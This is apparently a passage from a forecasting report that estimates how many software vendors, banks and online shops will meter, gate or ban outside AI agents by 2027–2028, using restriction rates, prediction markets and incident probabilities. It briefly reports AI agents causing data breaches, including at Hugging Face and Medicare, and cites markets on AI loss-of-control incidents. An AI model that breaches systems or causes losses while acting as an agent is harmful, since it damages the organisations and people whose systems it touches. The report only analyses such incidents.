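The dates give a rough value for *a*. From the release of OpenAI's Operator in January 2025 until early December 2026, the panel's platforms were open for a total of about 38 platform-years (one platform-year is one platform open for one year). Fourteen restrictions in that time is a rate of 0.37 per platform-year. This treats the unclear cases as open.

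| Group | Restrictions | Platform-years open | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business software | 5 | 17.8 | 0.28 |
| Banking | 5 | 9.0 | 0.56 |
| Retail, listings and travel | 4 | 11.1 | 0.36 |

The rate rose from about 0.09 in 2025 to about 0.76 in 2026. Better agents, Muse's launch and imitation could all have contributed. Projecting 0.76 forward would be a mistake because the platforms with the strongest reasons to restrict agents have mostly done so, and Salesforce and Shopify have built products around admitting agents. For business software, 0.3 seems a fair middle value. For retail, where the panel's bias is probably larger, 0.2 seems better.

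No restricted platform in the panel has reopened, but the data cover only about six platform-years of restriction. If *r* were 0.2, there would still be a 28% chance of seeing no reopening in that time.

CustomerThink predicted in spring 2026 that SAP would soon drop its requirement for approved routes and rely on limits on traffic volume, because SAP can't reliably tell agents from people. SAP widened the routes but kept the requirement. Forrester argues that restrictions fail when the vendor's own product lags behind competitors, and cites Internet Explorer and Twitter's API. But Twitter moved from caps in 2012 to charges in 2023 even though developers left, so its history is poor evidence that platforms reopen. Regulators are a more reliable cause of reopening, as Meta found with WhatsApp. A middle value of 0.1 for *r* allows for some reopening from both competition and regulation.

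### What forecasters expect

No forecasting site or analyst seems to have published a probability that platforms will restrict outside agents. The closest prediction is in *Predictions 2026*, where Forrester expected 30% of business-application vendors to launch their own MCP servers during the year. At least six of the panel's 11 business-software platforms have one, but the panel over-represents large vendors. A vendor can also have an MCP server and still restrict agents, as SAP and ServiceNow do by using theirs to charge for access.

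Metering has the clearest support from analysts. *Forrester warns AI costs will cut B2C marketing plans* (Sugue, 2026) reports that Forrester expects more marketing software vendors to charge for each agent interaction in 2027. Forrester also expects marketing chiefs at consumer businesses to scale back a third of their AI projects as costs rise. If customers respond to the charges by using fewer agents, some vendors may lower them.

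Gartner (2026) predicts that more than 10 billion agents will clog public services by the end of 2030. Traffic on that scale would give governments a reason to restrict agents even if none of them did anything wrong.

There are more forecasts of incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Forrester* (2025) reported a prediction that a company's use of agents would cause a publicly disclosed data breach in 2026 and lead to employee dismissals. The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches partly match this prediction, although the agents were OpenAI's own test and research systems and no dismissals appear to have followed.

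On Manifold, a site where people trade predictions using play money, two small markets covered large losses:

- In May 2026, Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* gave a 25% chance of one causing over $100 million in damage that year.
- In April, Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* gave 21% for a company's own agent costing it over $1 billion, bankrupting it or halving its market value.

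The two prices are hard to reconcile, because a loss ten times as large should be much less likely. There are so few traders that neither price deserves much weight. No incident confirmed by early December is known to have caused a loss of either size.

In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, another forecasting site, gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would kill at least 100 people or cost $1 billion before 2032. Spread evenly over the period, that is a yearly rate of about 0.26. The May price on Manifold implies roughly 0.45 for the rest of 2026. A disaster at a single company would count for both questions but would not meet the threshold of harm to many organisations at once. But that threshold has no minimum dollar loss, so smaller events could meet it. An *m* of 0.4 is a reasonable middle value, with 0.2 and 0.8 as the low and high cases.

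Forecasters don't expect AI companies to solve the problem themselves. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Meta, or Alphabet CEO pledge AI autonomy limits before 2027?* shows a 10% chance of such a pledge and lists high-visibility incidents as something that could raise that chance.

### Chances of further incidents

The middle estimates below assume an average of 1 breach of a critical or government system per year and 0.4 incidents per year that hit many organisations. The ranges use half and double those rates. Only one breach of a government system has been publicly confirmed so far, but it happened within the past six months, and more agents are in use every month.

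| An agent causes, and someone confirms | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Another breach or loss at one organisation | Over 95% | Over 99% |
| Another breach of a critical or government system | 63% (39–86%) | 86% (63–98%) |
| Disruption or loss across many organisations at once | 33% (18–55%) | 55% (33–80%) |

Frequent small incidents could reduce a large one's effect on restrictions. Gartner predicts that by 2028, 25% of companies' security breaches will trace back to misuse of AI agents, according to *Gartner预警：2028年四分之一安全漏洞源于智能体滥用* (张, 2026). If that happens, platforms will already expect incidents, and restrictions will probably spread steadily rather than jump after a large one.

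### Projected shares

The forecast covers larger groups than the panel: the 50 largest business-software vendors, the 50 largest US banks and brokerages, and the 50 largest online shops in the United States. It starts from estimates that perhaps 35% of the software vendors and 25% of the shops now meter agents or impose stricter limits. Both estimates are judgments that correct for the panel's bias.

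| Group and case | *a* | *r* | Share at the end of 2027 | Share at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business software, low | 0.2 | 0.2 | 40% | 43% |
| Business software, middle | 0.3 | 0.1 | 48% | 57% |
| Business software, high | 0.45 | 0.05 | 57% | 70% |
| Online shops, low | 0.1 | 0.2 | 27% | 29% |
| Online shops, middle | 0.2 | 0.1 | 36% | 44% |
| Online shops, high | 0.35 | 0.05 | 46% | 59% |

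These shares leave out any jump after an incident. If an incident hit many organisations in mid-2027 and doubled *a* for software vendors to 0.6, their share at the end of the year would be 55% instead of 48%.

There is no need to project when banks will restrict agents, because by October 2026 most large banks already allowed agents no more than read-only access or were moving toward that limit. How long they will stay that strict is uncertain. The most likely change is from read-only access to approved routes that allow some payments.

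### The forecast

Each figure below is the percentage chance that more than half the group has adopted the step or something stricter. The ranges in brackets run from a low case, which assumes more reopening and no incident affecting many organisations, to a high case, which assumes imitation and such an incident in 2027.

| Group and date | Metered or stricter | Approved route or stricter | Read-only or stricter | Banned |
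|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business software, end of 2027 | 45 (25–65) | 20 (10–35) | 2 (1–5) | 1 (0–2) |
| Business software, end of 2028 | 60 (30–80) | 30 (12–50) | 3 (1–8) | 1 (0–3) |
| Banks and brokerages, end of 2027 | 92 (80–97) | 90 (78–96) | 60 (40–80) | 15 (5–30) |
| Banks and brokerages, end of 2028 | 93 (80–98) | 90 (75–97) | 40 (20–65) | 8 (3–20) |
| Online shops, end of 2027 | 20 (8–40) | 16 (6–33) | 5 (2–12) | 4 (1–10) |
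| Online shops, end of 2028 | 35 (10–60) | 28 (8–50) | 6 (2–15) | 5 (1–12) |

The 45% forecast for business software combines a 40% chance if no incident hits many organisations in 2027 with a 55% chance if one does. The difference is modest because an incident late in the year would leave vendors little time to react, and building a gateway takes months.

Most software vendors are very unlikely to ban agents, since customers pay for the software and many want to use agents with it. Shops are likely to stay divided. Amazon has advertising revenue to protect. It argued in court that AI agent traffic forces it to filter out fraudulent advert views before it can charge advertisers, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. Most shops have far less advertising revenue to lose, and many would welcome the extra sales.

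For incidents confined to one organisation, and for breaches of government systems, the race is over among software vendors and shops. The incidents came first. Banks are less certain, because most had long required customers to log in themselves. Only an incident that hits many organisations at once could still come before or after the norm, and the chances that restriction wins are:

- About 50% for business software. With *m* at 0.4, the model gives zero in the low case, 63% in the middle and 78% in the high case. The estimate gives the middle case half the weight.
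- About 30% for online shops, weighted in the same way.
- About 90% for banks, where restriction is probably the norm already.

### What would change these estimates

Several of these observations have fixed dates. The others are deadlines, after which the absence of news is also informative.

| Date | Observation | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | SAP's free period ends, and it charges for agents on every route | Metering the norm in business software by the end of 2027: from 45% to 50%, or to 40% if SAP charges for none |
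| End of March 2027 | Walmart reports large new sales through its agent gateway | Approved routes the norm among shops by the end of 2028: from 28% to 35% |
| End of April 2027 | JPMorgan lets approved agents make payments | Read-only the norm among banks at the end of 2028: from 40% to 30% |
| End of June 2027 | Workday and HubSpot both charge for outside agents' actions | Metering the norm in business software by the end of 2027: from 45% to 52%, or to 38% if neither does |
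| End of June 2027 | Amazon wins an enforceable order against Perplexity on contract grounds | Approved routes the norm among shops by the end of 2028: from 28% to 33% |
| End of June 2027 | Salesforce or Microsoft requires approved routes without a new incident | Approved routes the norm in business software by the end of 2028: from 30% to 45% |
| End of June 2027 | An agent has disrupted many organisations at once | Metering the norm in business software by the end of 2027: from 45% to 60% |
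| End of December 2027 | No agent has disrupted many organisations at once | Chance of such an incident during 2028: from 33% to 26% |

Strong sales at Walmart could encourage other shops to admit agents, but probably through gateways like Walmart's, which count as a restriction. Shops that now have no policy on agents would then welcome them more but also restrict how they get access.
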